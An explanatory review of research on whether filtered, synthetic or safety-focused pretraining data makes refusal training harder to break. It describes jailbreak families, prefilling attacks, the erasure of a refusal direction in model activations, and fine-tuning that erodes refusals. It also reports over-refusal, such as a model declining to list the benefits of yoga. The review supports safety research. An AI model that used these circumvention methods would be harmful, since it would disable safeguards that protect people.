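# Does synthetic and curated pretraining data change how robust refusal training is?

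## What refusal training, jailbreaks and curated pretraining data are

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. It starts after the model has learned to write and has picked up most of what it knows from trillions of words of text, mostly from the web. Users often find wordings that get around the refusals, and further training can erode them. Developers have become more selective about the text used in that earlier training. They filter it for quality or safety, and they replace some of it with text written by other language models. It is not obvious whether these choices should make the later refusals harder to break, easier to break, or neither.

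### From web text to a model that refuses

Pretraining is the first and longest training stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large text corpus. The resulting base model continues text but has no settled habit of answering or declining questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts paired with the desired answers, followed by preference training. A common form of preference training is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses two answers to each prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly or that pass a program's check.

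Models learn to refuse mainly through SFT and preference training. The proportions are visible in Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers publish all of its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model pretrained on about six trillion tokens. SFT for the smaller of the two reasoning models uses about 2.27 million examples, of which about 90,000, or 4%, come from three public safety collections. The DPO stage uses 200,000 prompts, about 6% of them from the same collections. The reinforcement learning stage covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and has no safety category. The safety prompts come from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe that counts safety among its core skills and that several later experiments reuse.

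Much of this post-training data is synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote it. For Olmo 3's SFT stage, DeepSeek R1, another company's model, wrote the answers to the safety prompts. For DPO, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a very small one wrote the rejected ones, so the answers in each pair differ more in the capability of the model that wrote them than in whether they refuse. Nobody disputes that synthetic text can teach refusals at this stage, but the effect of synthetic or filtered text earlier in training is uncertain.

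The training stages can also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues end pretraining with a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens, about 1% of which is SFT data from the Tülu 3 recipe. Unless the sampling left out the safety examples, the base model was trained on some refusals before its refusal training began.

### Kinds of pretraining text

Raw web text is text collected by automated crawlers. For open models, most of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers rarely train on it untouched. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents, cut them to 38.8 billion with simple rules against spam, repetition, adult sites and non-English text, and then to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates. Even text called "unfiltered" may have been processed. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) use the word for Common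 Crawl text that has already passed through a standard processing pipeline.

Quality-filtered text is web text that a classifier rates as good. A widely used example is FineWeb-Edu. Its makers had a Llama 3 model score web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, used 450,000 of those scores to train a classifier that takes less compute to run, and kept the pages that this classifier scored 3 or above, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on the dataset. The filtering reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024).

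Such a classifier measures quality only roughly, and it does not measure safety. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier reversed its decision on about 7% of them, accepting pages it would otherwise have rejected. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares the same classifier with another popular one. Only 368 web domains appeared in both classifiers' top thousand. Either classifier could give a high score to a clear page about nerve agents and a low score to an ill-tempered but harmless forum thread.

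Safety-filtered text is text from which developers have removed material they judged harmful for a model to learn from. They may remove toxic language or technical knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, gives the example of virology papers, which might make a model better at assisting with dangerous biology. According to the same survey, filtering is difficult because filters make mistakes, the web is multilingual, and whether a document is harmful often depends on who is reading it and why.

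Model-rewritten web text keeps the content of existing pages but changes the wording. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces a recent example, FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues tried two styles of rewriting, one that imitates an encyclopedia and one that turns a page into questions and answers. Question-and-answer text looks a lot like the conversations used in post-training.

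Some synthetic text is generated from scratch instead of being rewritten from a source page. Kang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters around random keywords from Common Crawl. The chapters were about 450 tokens long and often included exercises. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known models pretrained on this kind of text.

Real corpora mix these kinds of data, so a model "trained on synthetic data" has usually been trained on a lot of web text too. Researchers call a corpus, together with its filtering, deduplication and mixing choices, a data recipe.

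### What "robust" can mean

One meaning of robustness is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a refusal-trained model comply with a harmful request. Jailbreaks come in several families:

- Role-play templates wrap the request in a story or a persona. One template serves for many requests, and a well-known benchmark, HarmBench, combines 91 human-written templates with 300 harmful requests.
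- Many-example attacks fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, so that one more compliant answer becomes the likely continuation.
- Optimized suffixes are strings, often gibberish to a human reader, that a search algorithm adjusts until the model stops refusing. Attackers can run the search on one model and try the result on another.
- Multi-turn persuasion spreads the request over a conversation, or breaks it into parts that each look innocent.

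All of these jailbreaks leave the model unchanged. Developers train against the jailbreaks they know and attackers find new ones, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a game of cat and mouse.

Robustness can also mean that refusals survive further training, which changes the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data, such as school mathematics, and may erode refusals by accident. Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to remove refusals or restore a harmful capability. In both cases, the natural measure is refusal erosion, the drop in the model's refusal rate on harmful requests after fine-tuning. This kind of robustness matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. People with the weights can also weaken refusals in other ways, such as suppressing the internal activity that goes with refusing.

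A third property that often goes under the same name is a lack of the requested knowledge, though this isn't really about refusal. Tests for it ask the model technical questions in a dangerous field and count correct answers, ideally both before and after someone has tried to train the knowledge back in. Lacking knowledge only protects against requests where knowledge is the hard part. For example, a model with no virology in its pretraining data can still write a threatening letter or a fake news story.

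A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model pretrained without virology text might agree to help with a pathogen but produce confident nonsense. It would fail a test of refusal even though it lacks the knowledge to help. Another model might resist every jailbreak its testers know of, then lose its refusals after a short fine-tune. An experiment on pretraining data that measures one of these outcomes therefore provides little evidence about the others.

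### How attack success is counted

The usual score for jailbreaks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attacks that get a harmful answer, according to a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. This definition leaves a lot unspecified. Suppose testers give a model five jailbreak prompts and sample four responses to each.

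| Prompt | Responses | Not refused | Not refused, but garbled | Not refused, coherent, harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The same model can get different success rates depending on how its responses are scored and which prompts are included. With a judge that counts every non-refusal as a success, the rate is 7 in 20, or 35%. With one that counts only harmful responses, it is 4 in 20, or 20%. Excluding garbled responses gives 5 non-refusals in 18, or 28%. Counting a prompt as broken if any of its four responses is not a refusal gives 3 in 5, or 60%. If prompt E is a fairly innocent question, dropping it lowers the first figure from 35% to 19%.

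Published work has all of these problems. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then ran eight common judges on the same responses from two Llama models under an optimized-suffix attack. One author's labels put the true success rates close together, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier rated the older model more vulnerable (4.4% to 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool rated it less vulnerable (3.5% to 7.7%). The cutoff also matters when a judge grades harm from 1 to 5. Counting grades of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3% on the same grades.

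Sampling many responses per request can easily inflate an attack's measured success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that sampled 392 responses per request for one attack and only one for a rival attack. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also read the "harmful" requests in another study's set. Of ten meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly allowed.

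Their point about judge errors bears most directly on comparisons of pretraining data. Call the true success rate α. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The ASR that testers should then expect is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks on one model and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones, the expected ASR is 60%. If those rates are 76% and 16% on the other model, the expected ASR is 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. Models pretrained on different text may well write at different lengths and in different styles, and there is some evidence that judges' error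 rates vary with length and style. A textbook-trained model could therefore look safer or less safe than a web-trained one because of how it writes.

Garbled output is a related problem, especially with small models. Judges sometimes score nonsense as a successful jailbreak because it contains no refusal, so careful studies filter it out before scoring.

### The comparison that would answer the question

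The cleanest experiment would pretrain models of the same architecture and size on the same number of tokens, give them identical post-training, and vary only the pretraining data. It would also pretrain several models on each data recipe, because runs on the same recipe start from different random weights, usually process the documents in a different order, and so produce different models. If a model trained on filtered text has an ASR ten points lower than a model trained on raw text, but two runs on the raw text also differ by ten points, there is no reason to attribute the lower ASR to the filter.

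Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 25 data recipes from a public collection, with three pretraining runs on each, all at 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Each base model went through the same SFT and DPO, based on the Tülu 3 recipe, twice, with the training examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. For each model, they sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and computed the non-refusal rate for each prompt, which is the share of coherent responses that the judge did not mark as refusals. The safety training data contain jailbreaks gathered from real users, so they first dropped test prompts that overlapped with those data to avoid partly measuring memorization. They found that which jailbreaks work on a model depends much more on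 its pretraining run than on its data recipe.

Even this design covers only jailbreak prompts. A full answer would also test the same models after benign and adversarial fine-tuning, and measure what they know. It would need harmless prompts as well, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Researchers call the milder form of this over-refusal. Corpora with the same number of tokens can also produce models of different ability. A more capable model may give more usable harmful answers even if it refuses just as often, so a study needs to measure refusals and harm separately.

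The main obstacle is cost. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model cost about $2.75 million, nearly all of it for pretraining. Three runs on each of two corpora at that scale would cost more than $10 million, not counting the refusal tests. Researchers therefore mostly work with small models, change only part of the pretraining data, or compare finished models that differ in many other ways.

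## Why pretraining data might strengthen or weaken later refusal

Researchers disagree about whether pretraining on little harmful text strengthens or weakens later refusal. Some argue that it leaves refusal training with less to suppress, while others argue that it makes the model worse at recognizing harmful requests. Both camps accept that refusal training leaves much of the base model unchanged, and the best-known evidence comes from analyzing answers token by token.

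### Refusal training may change only the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with refusal training. It began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base version of the same model to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who apologize and decline don't usually go on to give instructions. So refusal training could get most of its effect just by making a refusal's opening words more likely.

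To check whether it works this way, Qi and colleagues ran the chat model and the base model on the same harmful answers and compared their next-token predictions at each position. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At position k it is

D(k) = Σ_v p_aligned(v | x, y_<k) × log [ p_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k) ],

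where x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and v runs over every token the model could produce next. Suppose that at the first position the base model gives 80% to an agreeable opening and 20% to a refusal, while the chat model gives 2% and 98%. The divergence is then about 1.48. If both models give the same probabilities at the tenth position, the divergence there is zero, and refusal training has changed nothing at that point. Qi and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Llama and Gemma models, with high divergence over the first few tokens and much less later.

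They trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with building a bomb and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. Once those reliably open with a refusal, training almost never penalizes what would come after a harmful opening.

Attackers can exploit this with prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42% of cases when five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and in 57% when 40 tokens were. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

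If this is right, pretraining data should matter most after an attacker gets past the opening of the response. Two models with identical refusal training might both refuse direct requests, but after a prefilled opening each would continue with whatever its pretraining made likely. Evidence against the argument would be two base models that differ a lot in how harmfully they continue such openings, but whose refusal-trained versions fail to refuse equally often under prefilling. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) finds that base models depend on a prefilled opening in much the same way as refusal-trained ones, which supports part of the reasoning.

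But refusal training can reach beyond the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with harmless data. The success rate of 40-token prefilling attacks fell from 57% to 4.5%. The model also lost less of its safety in benign fine-tuning, though adversarial fine-tuning still made it unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged preference training suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100. Pretraining data can make less difference when refusal training affects more of the response.

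### Less exposure might help

The shallow-alignment argument leaves open which pretraining text makes harmful continuations likely. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to harmful text. It argues that "alignment is not unlearning", because post-training only redirects or suppresses what a model picked up in pretraining, and further training can bring it back. Under its Outer Onion Hypothesis, post-training can peel away superficial risks but not those a model absorbed early in pretraining. On this view, developers should keep harmful text out of the pretraining data from the start.

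If this argument is right, filtered base models should complete harmful prompts less often, and their refusals should erode less under benign fine-tuning. The first prediction is fairly likely to hold. The second depends on harmful pretraining text being the main reason models comply with harmful requests, which is doubtful. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions in general, and a model that can write a persuasive business email can probably write a fraudulent one without having read any. If filtered and unfiltered models lost their refusals at the same rate, that would suggest compliance comes mostly from general instruction following.

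### Less exposure might hurt

To refuse a harmful request, a model must distinguish it from harmless ones. If it learns the distinction from examples of harm, filtering those examples out could leave it with a less clear concept of harm. Maini and colleagues suggested this after experiments in which the model with the cleanest pretraining data was not the safest after post-training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggested it after a similar result.

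Li, Chen and colleagues offer a geometric account. At each layer, a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of those activations. Models have more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept,

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of | v_i · v_j |,

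where each v is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. They trained tiny models with four dimensions on artificial sequences containing 12 features. With 12 directions in four dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.43. When a feature was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, and it dropped towards the average for the others, about 0.8, as they added more examples.

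Toxicity would be rare in a heavily filtered corpus, so the direction that represents it in the model's activations might overlap with those for unrelated concepts. Training the model to react to toxicity would then also affect how it handles harmless text. It could miss harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, or both. Li, Chen and colleagues found that simple classifiers could read toxicity from a 1-billion-parameter model's activations slightly more accurately when pretraining had included toxic forum posts.

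In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts such as which city is a country's capital. A linear representation of a relation consistently formed once its pairs of terms had appeared together often enough, regardless of when in pretraining they appeared. This took an average of about 1,000 appearances for one 7-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 for a 1-billion-parameter one. Nobody has shown that the concept "harmful" forms in the same way. If it does, an imperfect filter on a corpus of trillions of tokens would leave plenty of examples, and only very strict filtering would make the concept less distinct.

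### How models represent harm and refusal

Whether a blurred concept would weaken refusals depends on how models get from detecting harm to refusing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from five families. For each one they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

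r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless).

They did this at many layers and token positions and kept the single best direction, r. They then removed the part of every activation x that lies along r, using x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x), where r̂ is r scaled to length one. The models then answered harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might cause strain.

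Anyone with the weights can make the erasure permanent without using any examples of harmful answers. All five families were vulnerable despite having different pretraining data, so ordinary variation between corpora doesn't seem to protect against this attack.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found several directions that control refusal independently, as well as cones of directions that control it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are merely vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, but pushing along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, and the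 choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

A more important complication for the exposure arguments is that detecting harm and refusing are separate. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, researchers append a question to a harmless instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm. Pushing the activations along a "harmfulness" direction flips the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally leaves the answer at "No", even though the same push makes the model refuse ordinary requests. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, and adversarial fine-tuning also barely changes the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions diverge in certain layers across five model families. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that the internal signal of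 harm gets clearer as a harmful answer continues.

These studies weaken the case for keeping harmful text in pretraining data. If a jailbreak succeeds while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful, a sharper concept of harm won't stop it. The failure is in the link between that concept and refusal, which post-training builds. However, the studies used models pretrained on ordinary web data, and those models presumably already had a good enough concept of harm. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that base models largely separate harmful from harmless prompts before any alignment training. The concept therefore seems to come from pretraining, and strict filtering could still damage it.

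Researchers could test whether a blurred concept of harm makes filtered models refuse less reliably by training the same simple classifier on the activations of filtered and unfiltered models. If the classifier did equally well on both and the filtered model still refused less reliably, a blurred concept of harm would not be the explanation.

### Knowledge may differ from willingness

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering text related to biological threats out of pretraining data kept models ignorant of the subject through long adversarial fine-tuning. Other groups' filters for toxic and harmful text had given much less consistent protection. They conjecture that the results differ because filtering works better against knowledge than against propensities. Knowledge, in their sense, is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so a filter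 can remove nearly all of its sources. A propensity, such as a tendency to be rude or to attempt whatever a user asks, doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Almost any text in which one person helps another could teach a model to attempt whatever a user asks.

Merullo and colleagues' frequency thresholds fit the knowledge half of the conjecture, because a model is unlikely to form a clean representation of a fact that survives filtering in only a few dozen documents. The propensity half has less evidence behind it. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to follow instructions, so their biology experiments couldn't show how filtering affects refusals.

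If the conjecture holds, a biology filter should lower scores on dangerous biology questions and keep them low under attack, but leave the model just as likely to attempt an answer. It would be evidence against the conjecture if a short fine-tune restored the missing facts without supplying them, or if a toxicity filter durably reduced compliance across many kinds of jailbreak. The conjecture is hard to apply to skills like writing malicious software, which need precise knowledge but draw on a huge amount of harmless text. Even for rare facts, filtering protects only while the model can't get the information from another source. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when the prompt contained it.

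### Harmless facts can add up to a harmful answer

Even after documents are filtered out, a model can work out things that no document states. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of drugs and their effects, as part of the case for their own method of inserting safety judgments into pretraining text. Some of their training text runs forwards, from a drug to its effect ("drug B leads to heart failure"), and some runs backwards, from an effect to a drug that causes it. They count only going backwards from a dangerous effect as harmful, because it tells a user how to hurt someone. Forward statements about dangerous effects are ordinary warnings.

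They pretrained small models of 135 million parameters on different versions of this text, then trained them to refuse the harmful questions. All the models refused when asked directly. One model's training data contained no harmful backward statements, but it included the warnings, and the model had learned from safe examples to reason backwards. When its response was prefilled with a short opening, this model still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time, and benign fine-tuning raised the rate to 43.2%.

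A stricter filter that removed every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but it also cut accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. Rewriting the harmful statements to describe the effect as dangerous did worse than deleting them, with rates of 43% and 62%, presumably because the rewritten text still linked the effect to the drug.

Combining pieces is easy in the artificial world because the model needs only one reversal, which it has practised many times. Making a real weapon takes many facts and steps, and a small model might fail at that even with all the pieces available. More capable models should be better at combining pieces, so the problem probably grows with scale. It would be good evidence against the argument if a capable model that had read all the harmless pieces still couldn't produce the answer after an attacker removed its refusals.

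Composition also limits the knowledge conjecture. Filtering can produce lasting ignorance only if some essential piece of knowledge is confined to a small part of the corpus that developers can do without.

### Predictions for four kinds of data

Most of these arguments concern removing text, but they also have implications for adding it. Synthetic safety text could give a model clear examples of harm along with examples of refusal, which would avoid the drawback of filtering that worries Li, Chen and colleagues. If the text includes harmful passages that switch to refusals partway through, it could also change how the model continues after a harmful opening. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to an existing corpus improved the tendencies a base model brings to post-training, with no obvious need to filter the corpus as well.

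The effect of general synthetic text, such as machine-written textbooks, is harder to predict. Such text may contain little abuse or crime, in which case using it has the same possible benefits and drawbacks as filtering, even if nobody intended to filter. Question-and-answer text might also make a model more likely to answer any request. The predictions below assume identical refusal training across models.

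| Change to pretraining data | Resistance to jailbreaks | Survival of refusals under further training | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering harmful text | Better if there is less to suppress; worse if the concept of harm blurs | Better if compliance comes from harmful text; unchanged if it comes from general instruction following | Little change, unless the filter also catches technical documents |
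| Filtering dangerous knowledge | Same refusal rate, but less useful answers on the filtered topic | Little change in refusals | Lower, even after adversarial fine-tuning, unless the prompt or the remaining text supplies the pieces |
| Adding synthetic safety text | Better if it sharpens the concept of harm or shows refusals | Better if it changes what follows a harmful opening | Little change; rewritten documents may keep the dangerous facts |
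| Using general synthetic text | No clear prediction; depends on how much harmful text it replaces and on its format | No clear prediction, for the same reasons | Lower only where the synthetic text leaves out the relevant facts |

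## Changing only the last part of pretraining

Pretraining a new model on each corpus is expensive, so Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied only the end of pretraining. They continued pretraining six copies of one partly pretrained model, each on a different kind of text, and then gave all six the same post-training. After SFT, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training that was not aimed at safety then made all of them refuse less often, but the refusal rate fell least in the copy whose pretraining had ended on safety text. Another copy's pretraining ended on machine-written textbooks, which makes this a rare controlled test of how general synthetic text affects refusals.

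### Six branches from one checkpoint

The starting point was a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) of OLMo-2-1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3, after 49 billion tokens. Lu and colleagues trained each branch on 500 million more tokens from a single source. They call this stretch the final window, and it equals about 1% of the tokens that came before it. The sources were:

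- FineWeb-Edu, the educational web text described earlier, which serves as the baseline
- DCLM, web text that a different quality filter selected
- normative prose, about how people ought to behave
- safety text, heavy on harmful scenarios and critiques of them
- mathematical text
- Cosmopedia, a synthetic dataset of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by Mixtral, an openly released chat model

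No branch ended on raw web text, so the DCLM branch compares one quality filter with another. It can't show whether quality filtering itself helps or hurts.

All the branches then got their refusal training through SFT on 100,000 examples from a Tülu-style mixture that included safety examples. The DPO stage that followed used 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-scored answers that mainly rewards helpfulness, so in this experiment DPO is the later training that could weaken the refusals. Lu and colleagues repeated the post-training with three random seeds.

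After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. None of the other five branches differed significantly from the safety branch, but calling the branches "matched" slightly overstates their similarity. A test across all six gave an F statistic (variation between branches relative to variation between seeds) of 3.3, above the threshold of about 3.1 for significance at the 5% level with six branches and three seeds. Small differences probably existed already, but they can't explain the main result, because the safety branch started slightly behind the web branch.

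### How much refusal the branches lost

Lu and colleagues measure refusal erosion from the end of SFT to the end of DPO:

E(branch) = R_SFT(branch) − R_DPO(branch),

where R is the percentage of harmful requests that the branch refuses. Protection is the erosion that the safety window prevents, relative to the web window:

P(safety) = E(web) − E(safety).

The web branch fell from 89.5% to 57.3%, an erosion of 32.2 points. The safety branch fell from 88.2% to 64.2%, an erosion of 24.0 points. Protection is 32.2 − 24.0 = 8.2 points, so the safety window prevented about a quarter of the loss.

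These figures are averages over three sets of test prompts. The table shows the erosion on each set, in percentage points. It also includes a version of the model that went from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT without a final window.

| Test prompts | No final window | Web window | Safety window | Protection (web minus safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
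| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

About two-thirds of the average protection comes from XSTest, the smallest set, which has 200 unsafe prompts compared with 520 in AdvBench and 1,000 in BeaverTails. On AdvBench, adding 500 million tokens of ordinary educational web text prevented far more erosion than replacing web text with safety text did.

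That last comparison suggests that the effect of a final phase can depend on more than its content. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* gives a clearer example. A short extra phase on an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint reduced forgetting by 31% when the model was later trained on mathematics. The phase used an optimizer that favors weights that can change slightly with little effect on performance. Lu and colleagues used the same training settings in all six windows, so this doesn't undermine their comparison between sources. But the 13.8-point gap between a model with a safety window and one with no window overstates what the safety text itself contributed.

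The prompts are mostly plain harmful requests, without role-play templates, optimized suffixes or prefilled openings. The experiment therefore measures whether refusals survive further training, not how well the model resists jailbreaks.

### Why training for helpfulness erodes refusals

Preference data can contain examples that contradict refusal training. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind Olmo, reports that preference training improved Olmo 3's general abilities but also made it comply more with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. The interpretability company Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in the preference data in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. UltraFeedback may well contain similar pairs.

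Contradictory examples can't be the only cause of the lost refusals, because training on arithmetic erodes refusals too. Lu and colleagues took the web and safety branches after SFT and, instead of DPO, used reinforcement learning to teach them to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding only correct answers. Both branches went from near zero to about 59% accuracy. The web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1, which is 10.8 points less. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, both branches reached about 40% accuracy. The web branch lost 18.2 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 10.5.

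These runs are the closest the experiment comes to benign fine-tuning, and they make the result much more convincing. Both branches learned the arithmetic equally well, so the safety branch didn't keep its refusals by learning less. Lu and colleagues also found that DPO had changed the weights by almost the same amount in both branches. They did not test adversarial fine-tuning, where protection against accidentally losing refusals may not help much.

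The effect, measured in points, is smaller when there is less erosion to prevent. When Lu and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with about 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, DPO ran for roughly 160 steps instead of 469. The web branch lost only 9.1 points and the safety branch lost 6.8. The difference shrank to 2.3 points, but it was still about a quarter of the web branch's loss.

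### Synthetic textbooks and the other sources

Most of the other sources gave little protection, and DCLM and mathematics gave none. Normative prose helped slightly on AdvBench and XSTest but made results worse on BeaverTails. After DPO, the safety branch refused significantly more often than each of the DCLM, mathematics, normative prose and web branches.

The synthetic educational branch is harder to classify because, compared with the web branch, it had strong protection on XSTest, some on BeaverTails and little on AdvBench. The statistical tests compare each branch's overall refusal rate with the safety branch's. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if two branches did not really differ.

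| Branch compared with the safety branch | p after SFT | p after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Web (FineWeb-Edu) | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| DCLM | 0.424 | 0.014 |
| Normative prose | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| Mathematics | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| Synthetic educational text | 0.456 | 0.590 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that all four non-baseline alternatives gained little or no protection. That understates the synthetic branch's result, since its refusal rate after DPO was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch's. But the test is weak with only three seeds, and a p-value of 0.59 is not evidence that the two branches are equal. The fairest reading is that ending pretraining on synthetic textbooks did no visible harm to refusals and may have helped preserve them.

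It is unclear why this would help. Mixtral is itself a post-trained assistant, so its prose may resemble the answers used in SFT more than web pages do. Nobody has tested that explanation, which would require comparing synthetic textbooks from a chat model with similar human-written ones. The uneven results across the three prompt sets could also be partly noise.

Comparing the normative and safety branches gives more insight into what kind of content protects refusals. Lu and colleagues searched 4,000 documents from each corpus for several groups of keywords. The normative text contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, yet gave no consistent protection. The safety text stood out for its harmful scenarios and critiques. This is evidence against the idea that the model simply memorizes "I cannot help with that" during pretraining. It fits the argument that models benefit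 from seeing harm described and judged, although a keyword count over six corpora can't establish it. Examining the model's internals didn't provide an explanation either, because a probe based on Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction did not cleanly separate the web and safety branches.

### Safety text helped only when it came last

Lu and colleagues also trained two branches on the same DCLM text and the same safety text, in opposite orders. The branch that finished on safety text lost 2.6 points of refusal on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest, an average of about 21. The branch that finished on DCLM lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7, an average of about 36, and did no better than the branches trained only on web text.

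The total exposure was identical, so the benefit depended on when in pretraining the text appeared. If this holds more generally, a developer could add good safety text and lose its benefit by training on a few hundred million tokens of something else afterward.

An experiment that didn't test refusal complicates this. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, mixing in some of the post-training data. In one series, post-training taught the models about music and a later fine-tune taught them chemistry. After post-training, models with and without the early music data predicted music text about equally well, but after the chemistry fine-tune, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music. The pattern held when post-training taught instruction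 following instead, and the benefit also appeared in models with 1 billion parameters.

Feng and colleagues then held the total amount of music data fixed and moved some of it from post-training into pretraining. The models did worse on music right after post-training but retained more of it after the chemistry fine-tune. Both experiments show that scores taken right after post-training can miss a difference that appears after later training, so a developer who compares two models only at that point could choose the more fragile one.

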